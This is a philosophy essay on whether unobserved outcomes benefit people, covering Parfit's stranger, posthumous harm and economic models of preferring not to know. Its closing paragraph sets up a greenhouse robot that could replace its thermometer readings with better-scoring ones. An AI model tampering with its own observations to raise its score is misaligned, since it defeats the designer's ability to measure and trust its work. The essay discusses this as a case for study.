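Yu can still defend the difference between the duplicates, because he thinks the recovery is good for Parfit. He asks us to imagine that Parfit wants the stranger to recover but doesn't mind whether he finds out, and to compare him with a Parfit who never wanted the recovery. Yu finds it plausible that the one whose desire is satisfied has a slightly better life. The case of the two businessmen also supports him, since it shows that an unnoticed difference can seem to matter. But the businessmen wanted love for themselves, so a critic can accept the difference between them and still deny that there is one between the travellers.

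Forrester also objects that if every desire must come with a desire to know whether it is satisfied, then the desire to know needs one of its own, and so on. Most of a person's well-being would then depend on knowledge of their own desires. A defender might reply that the later desires could be much weaker. If their strengths were 3, 1, ⅓ and so on, they would add up to only 4.5.

Yu does not need this reply, because he claims only that most desires come with a desire to know. Forrester answers that some creatures may have no desires to know. In his example, a dog wants its owner to be home and doesn't realize that the owner is hiding in the bathroom. The dog has no concept of knowledge, so it cannot want to know where the owner is, yet it does not seem better off until it finds the owner. This is a good objection if the dog wants its owner to be in the building. If it wants the owner's company,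 its desire is still frustrated, and the unrestricted theory correctly implies that the dog is not yet better off.

### Accepting the benefit

Lukas accepts that the recovery benefits Parfit and tries to explain why it seems not to. Over a lifetime a person has a huge number of desires, perhaps millions, and most of them are about their own body, work, family and friends. People have many more desires about the things that matter most to them, as Roger Federer presumably does about tennis. Parfit's concern for the stranger is a single desire, and Lukas supposes it is rather mild. Satisfying it benefits him so little that we mistake the benefit for none at all.

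However, the small size of the benefit may not explain the intuition. Relieving an itch also adds very little to a life, but nobody doubts that it is good for the person. Parfit also described his desire as strong. Yu suggests a further test in which Parfit often meets strangers, forms a strong desire about each one's life, and never learns that all these desires are satisfied. With a hundred strangers and a strength of 5 for each desire, he would gain 500 points on Lukas's account. If he also wanted to know about each stranger with a strength of 3, he would gain only 200, because those desires would be unsatisfied. That is an improvement, but 200 points is still a lot for someone whose life seems no better.

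Lukas has a better answer to the complaint that nothing in Parfit changes when the stranger recovers. Like Kagan, he distinguishes a person from a life, but he thinks that well-being is about how good the life is for the person. A life includes relations to other things, such as living in St. Louis, which is part of Lukas's life but not a feature of his body or mind. Lukas thinks that a full biography should mention what someone wanted and whether it happened, as well as where they lived. On this view, the recovery changes Parfit's life without changing his mind or body. This shows how the recovery could benefit him, but not that it does, since a biography would also include many facts that are neither good nor bad for anyone.

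### What the traveller wants

These philosophers disagree about what benefits Parfit, but they all describe his desire as a desire for the stranger to recover. If he had wanted only to hear good news, his desire would have been frustrated, because no news came. The unrestricted theory would then imply that he was worse off, and the case would not be a problem for it, because there would be no surprising benefit to explain away.

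The awareness requirement does not change what people desire. A reviewer asked Forrester whether it conflicts with the idea that something can benefit people only if it appeals to them, since what appeals to them is the thing they want and not their awareness of it. Forrester agrees that the thing itself is what appeals to them. He compares it to a tuning fork. The fork is what resonates, but the sound also requires air and someone to hear it. Similarly, Parfit wants the recovery itself, but he must also be aware of it to benefit from it. Yu's desire to know is likewise an additional desire, with its own object and strength.

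Suppose that Parfit could pay for the stranger's treatment anonymously, knowing he would never find out whether it worked. A successful treatment would benefit him if every satisfied desire counts, but not if benefit requires awareness. He need not settle which theory is right before he pays, because he would be paying to save the stranger's life.

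## Wishes about what happens after one's death

Parfit might have learned one day that the stranger had recovered, but Irene, a botanist, wants something that can happen only after her death. She has spent forty years recording the mosses of a single valley. Too ill to publish a book herself, she asks her colleague Daniel to publish her research once she is dead. He promises, and she dies believing him. A year later Daniel burns the papers, and he dies soon afterwards. Irene had no family and nobody else knew that the papers existed, so nobody is left who could find out and be sorry for her.

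Many philosophers accept that Irene wanted publication itself, and not merely to believe that it would happen, but deny that the burning harmed her. On most accounts of how the burning could harm her, though, it did so only if she wanted publication itself. If she had wanted only to die confident of publication, the fire would not have frustrated that desire.

Heathwood (2025), in *Posthumous Harm*, assumes that people stop existing when they die, because there would be no special puzzle if Irene lived on somewhere and could be distressed by watching the fire.

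### Wills, promises and children

People write wills, ask friends for promises on their deathbeds, and set money aside for children who will spend it when they are gone. They seem to want certain things to happen at a time when they will have no beliefs at all. Such wishes do not lapse when the person dies. As Heathwood notes, nobody wants to be cremated only if they still want it when the time comes. Church (2010), answering a reader who wondered when it is right to keep a promise to someone who has died, would ask whether that person wanted it kept even after death, as Irene plainly did.

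Someone who thinks that people care only about their own beliefs could reply that a promise gives comfort. Daniel's promise let Irene sleep well for five years, and the fire did not change that. But it is hard to see why the promise would comfort her if she did not care about publication. Comfort also ends when the person dies. If it were all that people wanted, they should value a promise less as death approaches, yet many ask for one in their last hours. This is only suggestive, since a frightened person may greatly value an hour of peace.

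A will may also improve someone's reputation while they are alive, because neighbours think well of a parent who has provided for the children. But reputation cannot explain why some people make wills and tell nobody what is in them, and this explanation does not apply to Irene, whose papers were secret.

A third explanation is based on convention. Leaman (2009) suggests that if the living ignored the wishes of the dead, people might stop trusting their descendants and become less willing to pass on property. This explains well why the living keep up the practice, and it gives Daniel a reason to keep his word. But it doesn't explain why Irene asked for his word, because a convention of honouring wishes about what happens after death would be pointless if nobody had such wishes.

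Ordinary wills, like honest news of Paul, cannot show whether people want more than confidence, so we again need a choice that involves deception. Suppose Irene thinks there is a 0.6 chance that Daniel will publish, and she can afford one of two services. A lawyer could make Daniel's fee depend on publication, which would raise the chance to 0.8. A hypnotist could make her certain that he will publish, with no memory of the session, but the chance would stay at 0.6. If she values publication itself at 10 points, the expected value is 8 points with the lawyer and 6 with the hypnotist. If she instead values her own confidence, at 10 points times her credence, she gets 8 points with the lawyer and 10 with the hypnotist. People settling their affairs do not ask for this kind of hypnosis, but nobody has offered it to them.

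A parent's plans for her children are clearer evidence that she cares about something outside her own mind, because a child suffers if a guardian neglects him. But they are weaker evidence that the parent herself is harmed, since we may be reacting to what happens to the child. This problem does not arise with the book about mosses, because nobody suffers if it is not published.

### From a broken promise to a harm

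Luper observes that some people go to great lengths to carry out the final wishes of the dead, as if they could act in the dead's interests. George Pitcher's *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984), which argues that events after a person's death can harm that person, begins with promises. Hauskeller (2017) explains that Pitcher first wanted to establish that we can wrong the dead, because fewer people deny this than deny that we can harm them.

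Heathwood examines whether Daniel's having a reason not to burn the papers shows that burning them would harm Irene. If the possible harm to her was his reason, then posthumous harm is possible. But Daniel had other reasons, since he had made a promise and the papers were not his to destroy. We can remove these by supposing that lightning set fire to the papers before he could send them to a publisher, so that nobody wrongs Irene. If we still think that something bad has happened to her, we believe in posthumous harm. Otherwise, we were probably objecting to Daniel's conduct.

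A more widely used argument goes back to Aristotle, who compared the dead to living people who are unaware of what is happening to them. It has two premises:

1. An event can be bad for someone without affecting their experience.
2. If so, an event after someone's death can be bad for them.

The first premise rests on cases like that of Martin, whose wife deceived him all his life. For the second, suppose that Daniel burned the papers the day before Irene died and hid it from her. She would have died with the same false belief and contentment as if he had waited until the day after her death. If the earlier fire harms her, it seems arbitrary to deny that the later one does. Joel Feinberg and Parfit both argued along these lines, and Parfit concluded that desire theorists should accept posthumous harm and benefit.

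Parfit's own restriction on the theory does not prevent this. As Heathwood explains, Parfit thought that a desire can be about one's own life even if its fulfilment depends on what happens after one's death, so Irene's wish counts, although his wish for the stranger did not. Her wish fails Overvold's test for which desires count, however, because her book could come out with or without her, so on his view the fire does her no harm. But the test excludes too much, because it also implies that the book's publication would not in itself have benefited her even if she had lived to see it.

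Some arguments for posthumous harm don't depend on desires. Objective list theorists who include knowledge might count false belief as bad. Heathwood imagines that the actor Christopher Walken dies believing that Quentin Tarantino will win an Oscar next year. If Tarantino loses, then on this view Walken's life contained one more bad thing, a false belief. Irene's belief about Daniel was also false, but this cannot be the main thing that went wrong for her. If it were, losing her life's work would be about as bad for her as being wrong about the Oscars is for Walken.

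Pitcher's main contribution was to say whom the fire harms. We can describe a dead woman as she was when alive or as she is now, "mouldering, perhaps, in a grave", in Pitcher's words (quoted in *How to conceive the dignity of the dead?*). Burning the papers does nothing to the corpse, but on Pitcher's view it harms Irene as she was when alive, the woman who spent forty years on the mosses. His rough definition, quoted in Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead*, is that something harms a person when it is "contrary to one or more of his important desires or interests".

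In 1977 Feinberg proposed that the true subjects of harm are a person's interests, which can outlast the person. He withdrew this proposal in *Harm to Others* (1984) because it treated each interest as if it were "a little person in its own right", and he adopted Pitcher's view instead.

### When is Irene worse off?

Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because it has not come while we exist, and we no longer exist once it comes. By the same reasoning, the fire could not harm Irene, because she no longer existed when it happened.

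The argument relies on the principle that something can be bad in itself for a person at a time only if the person exists at that time. The principle does not limit when the cause of a harm can occur. If a company dumps toxic waste near the future home of a child who will be born in two years, the dumping may harm the child by making them ill, but the child exists when the illness comes. Defenders of posthumous harm therefore have to say when Irene was worse off, or explain why they don't need to.

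The table applies four answers to her case and to two others that Heathwood discusses. In the first, which comes from Richard Brandt, a six-year-old boy wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday but no longer wants to when the day comes. In the second, Fabienne, a new baseball fan, wants the Los Angeles Dodgers to have won the 2018 World Series, which they lost.

| When a frustrated desire harms the person | Irene | The boy, if he does not ride | Fabienne |
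|---|---|---|---|
| While the person has the desire | From 75 to 80 | At six | Now |
| When the event happens or fails to happen | A year after her death | At fifty | In 2018, before she cared |
| At the later of these two times | A year after her death | At fifty | Now |
| Only if the person has the desire at the time of the event | Never | Never | Never |

It seems natural to say that Irene was harmed when the papers burned, although she no longer existed then. By the same rule, Fabienne was disappointed years before she took any interest in baseball. Dating the harm to the wish or the event, whichever came later, solves Fabienne's problem but not Irene's.

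Some philosophers have tried to find something of Irene that survives to suffer the loss. Daniel Sperling proposes a "Human Subject" that always exists, though not physically. Christopher Frugé once suggested that people continue after death as abstract objects. But an abstract object is not conscious and never went looking for moss in a valley, so it is unclear what it could lose, or why its loss would be Irene's. Raymond Belliotti appeals to her life story, which plausibly continues after her death, but he concedes that making the story worse is not the same as harming her. Harriet Baber, whose view Frugé now prefers, denies that a person has to exist at the time of the harm. Her view doesn't require any part of Irene to survive, but few people who find Epicurus's argument compelling will accept it.

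Pitcher and the later Feinberg take the view in the first row. Irene was worse off from seventy-five to eighty because what she wanted then was not going to happen. If her desire has a strength of 10, publication would have added 10 points to her life and the fire subtracts 10. The whole 20-point difference falls in years when she was cheerfully labelling specimens.

Critics object that a fire cannot affect the past, so it cannot harm a life that is already over. Pitcher's defenders reply with cases like the following. Mia smokes a cigarette and announces that it is her last. Five years later she smokes another, which makes it true that the earlier one was not her last. The later cigarette did not change the earlier one. Mia's announcement was about the future, so whether it was true depended on what she did later. Irene's desire was also about the future. On this account, it was true all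 along that her desire would be frustrated, although nobody could have known that, and having the desire made her worse off all along.

Joan Callahan finds it hard to accept that a wrongdoer would then be to blame before doing anything wrong. Belliotti replies that we can date the harm to Irene's last years and still blame Daniel only from the day he lit the fire.

This answers the charge of backward causation, but it leaves a better objection. James Stacey Taylor, who rejects posthumous harm, grants that later events can make earlier descriptions true, but he asks for a reason to think that harm works this way. Mia's cigarette was no worse for not being her last. Heathwood answers that if having a frustrated desire is itself a harm, then whatever makes Irene's desire a frustrated one makes her worse off, and nothing more needs explaining. That conditional is correct, but a sceptic will deny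 that having a frustrated desire is itself a harm. Suppose two Irenes live lives that are the same in every detail until they die, and then one's book comes out and the other's papers burn. The cigarette example shows how it can be true that the second Irene's desire was frustrated, but it gives no reason to think that this was bad for her.

Another answer is that the fire harmed Irene at no particular time. Nagel wrote that although a person has a definite place in time, the good and bad things that happen to them need not. This can't be true of all harms, since a headache is bad for someone while it hurts. It is also implausible that only harms to the dead lack a time. If Daniel had burned the papers while Irene was alive and unaware, most people who think this harmed her would say that it did so from then on. It would be strange if the harm had no time just because he burned them a week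 later, after she had died.

### Desires that people no longer have

Taylor defends hedonism, which implies that Irene lost nothing because she felt nothing. Sceptics have a stronger argument that works even if frustrated desires can be bad for people. Brandt pointed out that we ignore our past desires when deciding what would be good for us now. Nobody would urge a reluctant man of fifty to ride a roller coaster just because he wanted to when he was six. The dead have only past desires, so by the same reasoning, fulfilling those desires does not benefit them. Forrester's view in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* has the same result, because it holds that people benefit only while they have a desire and its object is the case.

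Douglas Portmore argued in 2007 that even desire theorists should reject the idea of posthumous harm, though other writers sometimes count him among its defenders. He thought nobody had explained which desires are about one's own life in a way that would include a wish for posthumous prestige. He also thought a plausible desire theory would count only desires whose fulfilment does not depend on the future, which would exclude Irene's desire.

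Defenders can answer that the boy wanted to ride only if he still felt like it, whereas Irene's wish had no such condition. But even if the boy had insisted that he wanted to ride at fifty whether or not he still felt like it, not riding seems no loss to him. Defenders might say instead that his desire lapsed because he changed his mind, whereas Irene never changed hers. Heathwood replies that we could ignore the boy's desire just as easily if he had lost it through a blow to the head.

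That reply is less convincing in Irene's case. If a stroke at seventy-eight had left her cheerful but indifferent to moss, many people would still think it a pity for her that forty years of her work was destroyed. The boy's wish was a whim, while Irene had organized her life around hers, and that difference may explain our reactions better than whether the desire lasts. A defender who accepts this explanation needs a reason to count important past desires but ignore trivial ones.

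A further reply is that frustrating a past desire does harm the person, but the harm lies in the past, and people reasonably care less about past harms. Parfit imagined waking in hospital, unsure whether he had endured ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or would endure one hour tomorrow. He would prefer the ten hours, because they would be over. This reply explains the roller coaster case, but it also gives Daniel an excuse. With the matches in his hand, he could reason that any harm he did would fall on years that Irene had already lived, and so give him no reason to stop. Heathwood notes that people other than the victim may not be entitled to discount the past in this way, and that what is reasonable for pain may not be reasonable for frustrated desires.

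However this turns out, Taylor and Portmore can agree with Pitcher about what Irene wanted. Portmore's argument requires him to agree, since he excludes her desire on the grounds that whether it is fulfilled depends on what happens later.

### How people rate finished lives

Heathwood has the impression that most people, if asked, deny that anything can harm them after they die. Christopher Belshaw, in *Posthumous harms*, thinks many people believe in such harms. Neither cites a survey, but an experiment is relevant to the question.

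In *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, Rozin and Stellar (2009) gave 68 American students eighteen short life stories to rate from 0 to 100. In one story, Alex discovers a drug that cures a painful disease, and the world praises him until he dies. In a second version, people find out after his death that the drug causes birth defects and has done more harm than good. In another story, Jose, a political activist, dies in prison as a traitor, and in the second version his country later honours him as a hero. The students rated both versions of each story, mixed in with the others, and could not look back at their earlier answers.

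| Story and rating | Told up to death | With the later event |
|---|---|---|
| Alex: how good the life is | 86.0 | 57.9 |
| Alex: total happiness in it | 84.8 | 71.7 |
| Jose: how good the life is | 24.6 | 46.1 |
| Jose: total happiness in it | 30.0 | 38.8 |

The changes are large compared with those for an uneventful life, whose average goodness rating moved by only 2.9 points when the students rated it twice. That life, of a small-town man who liked fly-fishing, scored 68.1, so the discovery about the drug took Alex's rating from well above the man's to well below it. A separate group found the two versions of Alex's life about equally engaging, which suggests the students were not simply rewarding a better story. However, that group found Jose's life much more engaging with the later honour.

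However, the students' estimate of how happy Alex was also fell by 13.1 points, even though nothing that happens after his death can alter that. Rozin and Stellar suggest that the bad news may have affected how the students judged everything in the story, or that they may have had trouble setting aside what they knew and Alex did not. If the same thing shifted the ratings of goodness by as much, then by crude subtraction it would account for 13.1 of the 28.1 points that Alex lost and 8.8 of the 21.5 that Jose gained.

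Alex's story also doesn't separate a later event from a later discovery. The drug was presumably doing damage while he was alive, so students may have rated his life lower because of what he did during it. Jose's case is closer to Irene's, because the honour came after his death. Even in his case, the students rated how good they personally found the life, not how good it was for Jose, and nobody asked them whether anything after death had harmed or benefited anyone. How religious the students were made almost no difference to their ratings, but Rozin and Stellar did not ask whether they believed in an afterlife.

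People may also find it hard to imagine that the dead have no minds. *The Harm-Made Mind* describes experiments in which people who saw someone intentionally harm a corpse attributed more of a mind to it. Readers who picture Daniel starting the fire may therefore half imagine that Irene can still mind. They would be less likely to do so if lightning started it, and a study comparing the two cases would help show how much the judgement that she was harmed depends on there being a culprit.

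## A medical test result left unread

Irene could never have learned what became of her papers, but people sometimes choose not to learn about something they care about. Suppose Elena is pregnant and carries the gene for Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disease that impairs movement and thought and shortens life. Her child has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene. A prenatal test would show whether the child has it, but Elena declines the test.

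Alaoui (2012), in *The value of useless information*, points out that parents like Elena may never find out whether their child has the gene. The disease usually appears between the ages of 35 and 55. If Elena is 30 when her child is born, she would be between 65 and 85 when the child reaches that age, and her own illness would probably have killed her already. Without the test, the child's health is an unresolved lottery for her, meaning a gamble whose outcome occurs without her ever observing it. She wants the child to be free of the gene, and the child already either has it or doesn't, but she prefers not to know.

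### Testing a child and testing oneself

Parents often make Elena's choice. An earlier version of *The value of useless information* (Alaoui, 2008) cites two studies of demand for prenatal testing. Adam and colleagues found that demand was low, and Simpson and colleagues found that it was significantly lower than demand for predictive testing, in which adults learn their own status. Many people refuse the predictive test too, but some who want to know their own status do not want to know their unborn child's.

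An adult who declines the predictive test is mainly choosing to find out later, because she will usually learn the answer anyway when she either falls ill or grows old without symptoms. A parent who declines the prenatal test may be choosing never to find out, so Alaoui treats this as a different kind of preference.

Parents may also have other reasons to decline. The procedure carries a small risk of miscarriage. Those who would never end a pregnancy have less use for the result, though it could still affect how they bring up the child. Some fear that other people would treat a child with the gene differently. The test also takes away the child's chance to decide whether to know. If a parent has not been tested herself, a positive result would almost certainly mean that she has the gene too. Because some of these reasons concern the child's welfare and not the parent's peace of mind, we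 cannot infer from low demand for the test how many parents prefer to remain in doubt.

### Why expected utility leaves out observation

Suppose Elena's utility is 100 if the child is free of the gene and 0 if not. As with Ruth's honest search for Paul, a test whose result she cannot use leaves her expected utility at 50. Standard expected utility theory describes a gamble only by its outcomes and their probabilities, not by whether Elena will observe the outcome, so it cannot represent a preference for observing it or for staying in doubt. If the result would help her make a decision, the theory implies that she should want it.

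We might try to fix this by including her knowledge in the outcomes, so that "free, observed" and "free, unobserved" can have different utilities. Alaoui argues that this does not work:

1. If Elena is already certain that the child is free of the gene, observing it adds nothing, so "free, observed" and "free, unobserved" must have the same utility.
2. For the same reason, "affected, observed" and "affected, unobserved" must have the same utility.
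3. The theory uses these same utilities whatever the probabilities are.
4. Therefore, Elena must be indifferent between observing and not observing at every probability.

Giving doubt its own fixed score, such as 60, doesn't work either, because the score should depend on how likely good news is. If the probability that the child is free of the gene is 0.999, Elena is almost certain of good news, so her situation should be worth nearly 100. If the probability is 0.001, it should be worth nearly 0.

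The argument holds only if the outcome labels leave out how confident Elena is. Labeling an outcome "free of the gene, while Elena's credence was 0.5" would avoid the problem, and some economists let beliefs affect utility in this way.

Alaoui also argues that we should not evaluate doubt by averaging the utilities of the two outcomes, because Elena does not expect to "obtain" either of them from her own point of view. This makes sense if people receive utility only when they find out, but people can value how the world is without ever finding out. Someone who cared only about the child's health would be indifferent to information that nobody could use. The standard theory would describe her correctly, but it fails for people who also care about what they know or believe.

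### Alaoui's model

In Alaoui's model, a person chooses between gambles that have two kinds of prize. She may receive an outcome that she observes, or an unresolved lottery, in which case she knows the odds but never sees the result. The simple version of the model assumes that:

- She can compare any two gambles, and her rankings are consistent.
- Small changes in the probabilities do not make her preferences jump.
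- If she prefers one gamble to another, she still prefers it when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. This applies to unresolved lotteries as well.
- If an outcome is certain, it makes no difference to her whether she will observe it.

These assumptions allow us to represent her preferences by a single number for each gamble X:

W(X) = Σ qᵢ u(zᵢ) + Σ qⱼ u(v⁻¹(E v(fⱼ)))

The first sum is the ordinary expected utility of the outcomes she observes. zᵢ is an outcome, qᵢ is the probability that she receives and observes it, and u(zᵢ) is its utility.

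The second sum covers unresolved lotteries. She ends up with the unresolved lottery fⱼ with probability qⱼ. We score the lottery's possible outcomes with a separate function, v, and average the scores to get E v(fⱼ). The inverse function, v⁻¹, converts this average into the sure outcome that she would consider just as good as the lottery, and u gives the utility of that outcome.

Suppose z measures how well things go, from 0 to 100, and Elena faces equal chances of 0 and 100. Let u(z) = √z and v(z) = z. If she will observe the outcome, the gamble's expected utility is 0.5 × √0 + 0.5 × √100 = 5. If she will not, the average of v is 50, so the gamble is equivalent to a sure outcome of 50, which has a utility of √50, or about 7.07. She therefore prefers not to know.

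Other choices of u and v give different results. Values in the table can be compared within a row but not across rows.

| u, for observed outcomes | v, for unresolved lotteries | Value if observed | Value if unresolved | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √z | z | 5 | 7.07 | Not to know |
| √z | √z | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| z | √z | 50 | 25 | To know |

The formula also covers cases in which Elena might learn the outcome. In the first row, if she has a 0.2 chance of living long enough to see it, the gamble is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 7.07, or about 6.66.

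She might even refuse information that she could use. Suppose learning of a bad result would let her improve the outcome from 0 to y. Observing would then be worth 0.5 × √y + 0.5 × 10, which exceeds 7.07 only if y is greater than about 17. If y were only 10, she would still prefer not to know. She would therefore give up some of the child's expected welfare to remain in doubt, but not an unlimited amount.

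### When doubt is better than knowledge

A utility function is concave if it rises ever more slowly, as √z does. The more concave it is, the more a person dislikes gambles compared with a sure outcome. Alaoui calls a person who prefers not to observe outcomes "doubt-prone". According to one sentence in the introduction to the 2012 paper, v is more concave than u for such a person if she is also risk-averse about unresolved lotteries. But in the paper's formal result, u must be more concave than v. The 2008 version and Elena's example both agree with the formal result.

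We can check the direction by writing u as a function λ of v. Elena prefers not to know when

λ(E v) > E λ(v)

The left side is the value of the unresolved lottery, and the right side is the value of the observed one. By Jensen's inequality, a concave function of an average is never less than the average of the function. In the example, λ is the square root, so the left side is √50, or about 7.1, and the right side is (√0 + √100) / 2, or 5. Elena values the gamble less if she will see the result, so she chooses not to see it.

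A more general version of the model offers another explanation for why people prefer doubt. It gives each person a weighting function, w, which can make her treat a good outcome as more likely than it is when she will never observe it. Suppose that u and v are both √z, so that Elena would ordinarily be indifferent, but she gives the 0.5 chance of a good outcome a weight of 0.6 if she won't observe it. The unresolved lottery is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, against 5 if she observes the outcome, so she prefers doubt.

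### Never finding out and finding out later

In 1978, David Kreps and Evan Porteus developed a model for people who care when uncertainty resolves. It can represent someone who will eventually learn whether she has Huntington's disease but would rather find out later. In experiments, people often prefer to learn things early, though in some situations they prefer to wait.

Alaoui acknowledges that, for a single choice, the model of never finding out is mathematically almost equivalent to the model of finding out late. They differ when there are several periods, because an unresolved lottery, unlike an early stage of a gamble, leads to nothing further, and a person's attitude to it may change over time.

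Suppose a laboratory has sent Elena her child's result in a sealed envelope. She wants to leave it unread today but expects to become curious and open it next year. Because she would eventually read the result if she kept it, with the numbers from the first example, keeping the envelope would be worth 5 to her and burning it would be worth 7.07, so she would be willing to pay to have it burned. Alaoui gives a similar example of a man who pays to destroy a letter containing the result of his child's paternity test. Adding more dates to Kreps and Porteus's model would not produce this preference.

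### Beliefs with a value of their own

Other economists assume that beliefs affect utility directly. In 2001, Andrew Caplin and John Leahy proposed a model in which people have feelings about the future, such as anxiety, while the outcome is still uncertain. Russell Golman and George Loewenstein assume that people also gain or lose utility by thinking about particular beliefs. On their view, bad news can hurt by drawing attention to an unpleasant belief as well as by changing what someone believes. They use the term "information gap" for a question that a person is aware of but cannot answer.

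*The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which people wanted information more when they expected good news, when a gap in their knowledge had opened recently, and when the information seemed important, even if it could not help them decide anything. This last finding fits poorly with the idea that people generally prefer doubt. If we multiply Elena's utilities by ten because the result matters more to her, the advantage of not knowing also grows, from 2.07 to 20.7, so a doubt-prone person should avoid important information more strongly. But people who like to know should seek it more strongly, and they may have been the majority in these experiments.

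Alaoui's formula has no separate term for belief, yet it can describe someone who values belief. In Elena's example, the value of never observing the outcome depends only on her credence, p, that the child is free of the gene. It is 10√p, whereas the value of observing is 10p. There are at least two ways to interpret this:

- **Only belief matters.** Elena values her own confidence, and 10√p is its value to her.
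- **The child and doubt both matter.** The expected score of her world-directed value is 10p. The remaining 10√p − 10p is the comfort of being in doubt, which is 0 when she is certain and about 2.07 when p is 0.5.

Elena makes the same choices about honest tests under both interpretations, but her choices differ if someone offers her a false certificate that would convince her the child is free of the gene. If only belief matters, the certificate would raise the value from 7.07 to 10, and she should accept it. If the child and doubt both matter, the certificate would leave the expected score for the child at 5 but remove the comfort of doubt, lowering the total from 7.07 to 5, and she should refuse it. People cannot manipulate their beliefs in Alaoui's model, so we cannot use it to determine which interpretation is right.

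### Avoiding evidence about oneself

People may also want to avoid learning about their own abilities. Alaoui uses the model to explain self-handicapping, in which people reduce their own chances of success. In a 1978 experiment, Berglas and Jones found that men took drugs that interfered with their performance. The researchers thought that people do this to protect their self-image.

In Alaoui's example, a man has a 0.5 chance of being talented. If he is, he earns a reward of 100 with a probability equal to his effort, e, which ranges from 0 to 1. If he isn't, he earns nothing. Effort is no burden to him, so by ordinary reasoning he should try as hard as he can. But the result would reveal whether he is talented if he made full effort, and he would learn nothing if he made none.

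Suppose he is doubt-prone in the same way as Elena, and that knowing he is talented would be worth 100 points to him. His optimal effort is then about 0.92. If that knowledge would be worth 1,000 points, his optimal effort falls to about 0.30, because protecting his self-image matters much more than the reward. He never deceives himself and interprets all the evidence correctly, but he arranges to have less of it.

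Whether people will learn the result can also affect whether they gamble. *Essays on the Information Acquisition of Doubt-Prone Decision Makers* (Alaoui, 2010) discusses studies of a Dutch lottery in which more people bought tickets if they would find out whether their ticket had won even if they hadn't bought it. Researchers usually explain this as a wish to avoid regret. A doubt-prone person, who prefers not to know, would behave the same way, because staying out of the lottery no longer keeps her from finding out.

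### Choosing not to know what one does to others

*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Kuang, Dana and Weber, 2007) reports an experiment in which people could avoid learning how their choices affected someone else. Each participant chose between option A, which paid them 6 dollars, and option B, which paid them 5. In the baseline version, another person would receive 1 dollar under A and 5 under B. Of 19 participants, 14 (74 per cent) chose B, giving up a dollar so that the other person would get four more.

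In the version with hidden information, a coin toss decided how much each option paid the other person. Heads kept the baseline payments, while tails swapped the other person's payments between the two options, which made option A better for both people. Participants could click a button to see the result for free before they chose, and the other person would never know whether they had looked.

| What participants did | Number | Share |
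|---|---|---|
| Did not look at the coin toss | 14 of 32 | 44% |
| Chose A, among those who did not look | 12 of 14 | 86% |
| Chose the option that gave the other person 5 dollars, among those who looked | 15 of 18 | 83% |
| Chose the fair option, when the coin had landed heads | 6 of 16 | 38% |

The 83 per cent figure may overstate the generosity of those who looked, because it includes people who saw tails and could help the other person while earning more themselves. The last row is a better comparison with the baseline. When fairness cost a dollar, 74 per cent chose it if they had to know the consequences, but only 38 per cent did if they could avoid knowing.

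This is difficult to explain if people are simply selfish or altruistic. A selfish person would choose A in the baseline. An altruist who chose B there would want to look, because she could then keep the extra dollar whenever it did no harm. Suppose each dollar she receives is worth one point to her, and the other person receiving 5 dollars instead of 1 is worth 1.2 points. In the baseline, B is worth 5 + 1.2 = 6.2 points and A is worth 6, so she would choose B. With hidden information, looking is worth an average of 5.5 + 1.2 = 6.7 points and choosing A without looking is worth an average of 6 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 6.6, so she should look.

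But if she evaluates the other person's unseen payment as Elena evaluates her unresolved lottery, the 0.5 chance of the larger payment is worth 1.2 × √0.5, or about 0.85, instead of 0.6. Choosing A without looking is then worth about 6.85, and she prefers not to look. The model can therefore account for someone who is fair when she knows the consequences and selfish when she can avoid knowing them. This does not show that doubt-proneness is the correct explanation.

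### How well the result holds up

Later experiments have confirmed that many people choose not to look. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) found the same pattern in a double-blind version of the game, which makes it less likely that participants were only trying to impress the experimenters. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) compared 14 studies of the game. The share of participants who remained ignorant ranged from 16 to 73 per cent across the studies, with a median of 44 per cent, the same as in the original.

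*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis covering 6,531 participants, found that 40 per cent avoided easily available information. The option to remain ignorant reduced altruistic behaviour by 15.6 percentage points, less than half the 36-point fall in the original experiment, which compared groups of only 19 and 16 people.

Not all the participants who didn't look were avoiding the truth. A selfish participant has no use for the information, since she will choose A anyway. Others may not have been paying attention, and some people avoid information only if they can do so without deciding to. Grossman and Hua describe an experiment in which far fewer participants remained ignorant when they had to choose actively whether to see the payments, and fewer still when the payments appeared by default. In another experiment, putting the decision to look and the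 choice of payments on separate screens also reduced ignorance substantially.

But inattention cannot explain everything. Some participants have remained ignorant even when it cost them money. They also readily click the button when ignorance would not give them an excuse to be selfish. Vu and colleagues also find evidence that people use ignorance to excuse selfish choices and still think well of themselves.

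### What people who avoid information care about

Someone who avoids free and honest information because she would rather not know it cares about more than the outcome. If she cared only about how the world is, she could have a reason to seek information that might help, but no reason to prefer not knowing. Refusals like Elena's are therefore evidence that people care about their own beliefs, or about feelings that depend on them.

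They are much weaker evidence that people care only about their beliefs. People may want not to know whether a desire has been satisfied, just as they often want to know, but this is an additional desire. Elena can want her child to be healthy and also want to be spared bad news. Her dread of the result, like the comfort Irene took in Daniel's promise, suggests concern for the outcome itself, although she may also fear what the result implies about her own health or how others would judge her.

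The participants who chose not to look are harder to interpret. A person who gives up a dollar only when she knows that it helps may care more about thinking of herself as fair than about what the other person receives. Or she may follow a rule that requires sacrifices only when someone else will clearly suffer without them. Spiekermann and Weiss (2016), in *Objective and Subjective Compliance*, distinguish people who think the right action depends on the facts from people who think it depends on what they believe. They argue that the first group seeks as much information as possible, while the second seeks only information that they expect to reduce their moral obligations. Someone in the second group could still want the other person to do well, but not enough to look for reasons to give up her own money.

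People can even choose ignorance in order to help others. Grossman and Hua mention studies in which a few participants avoided learning the payments because knowing them might have tempted them to act selfishly instead of generously.

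## An artificial agent that can alter its own observations

A person can avoid information by leaving a test result unread, but an artificial agent might be able to replace its observations with ones that score better. Suppose an engineer, Nadia, builds a robot to keep a greenhouse warm overnight. She could score the robot by what its thermometer shows, or by its estimate of how warm the plants are. Both rules lead to the same behaviour while the thermometer works, but not if the robot can set the display itself.

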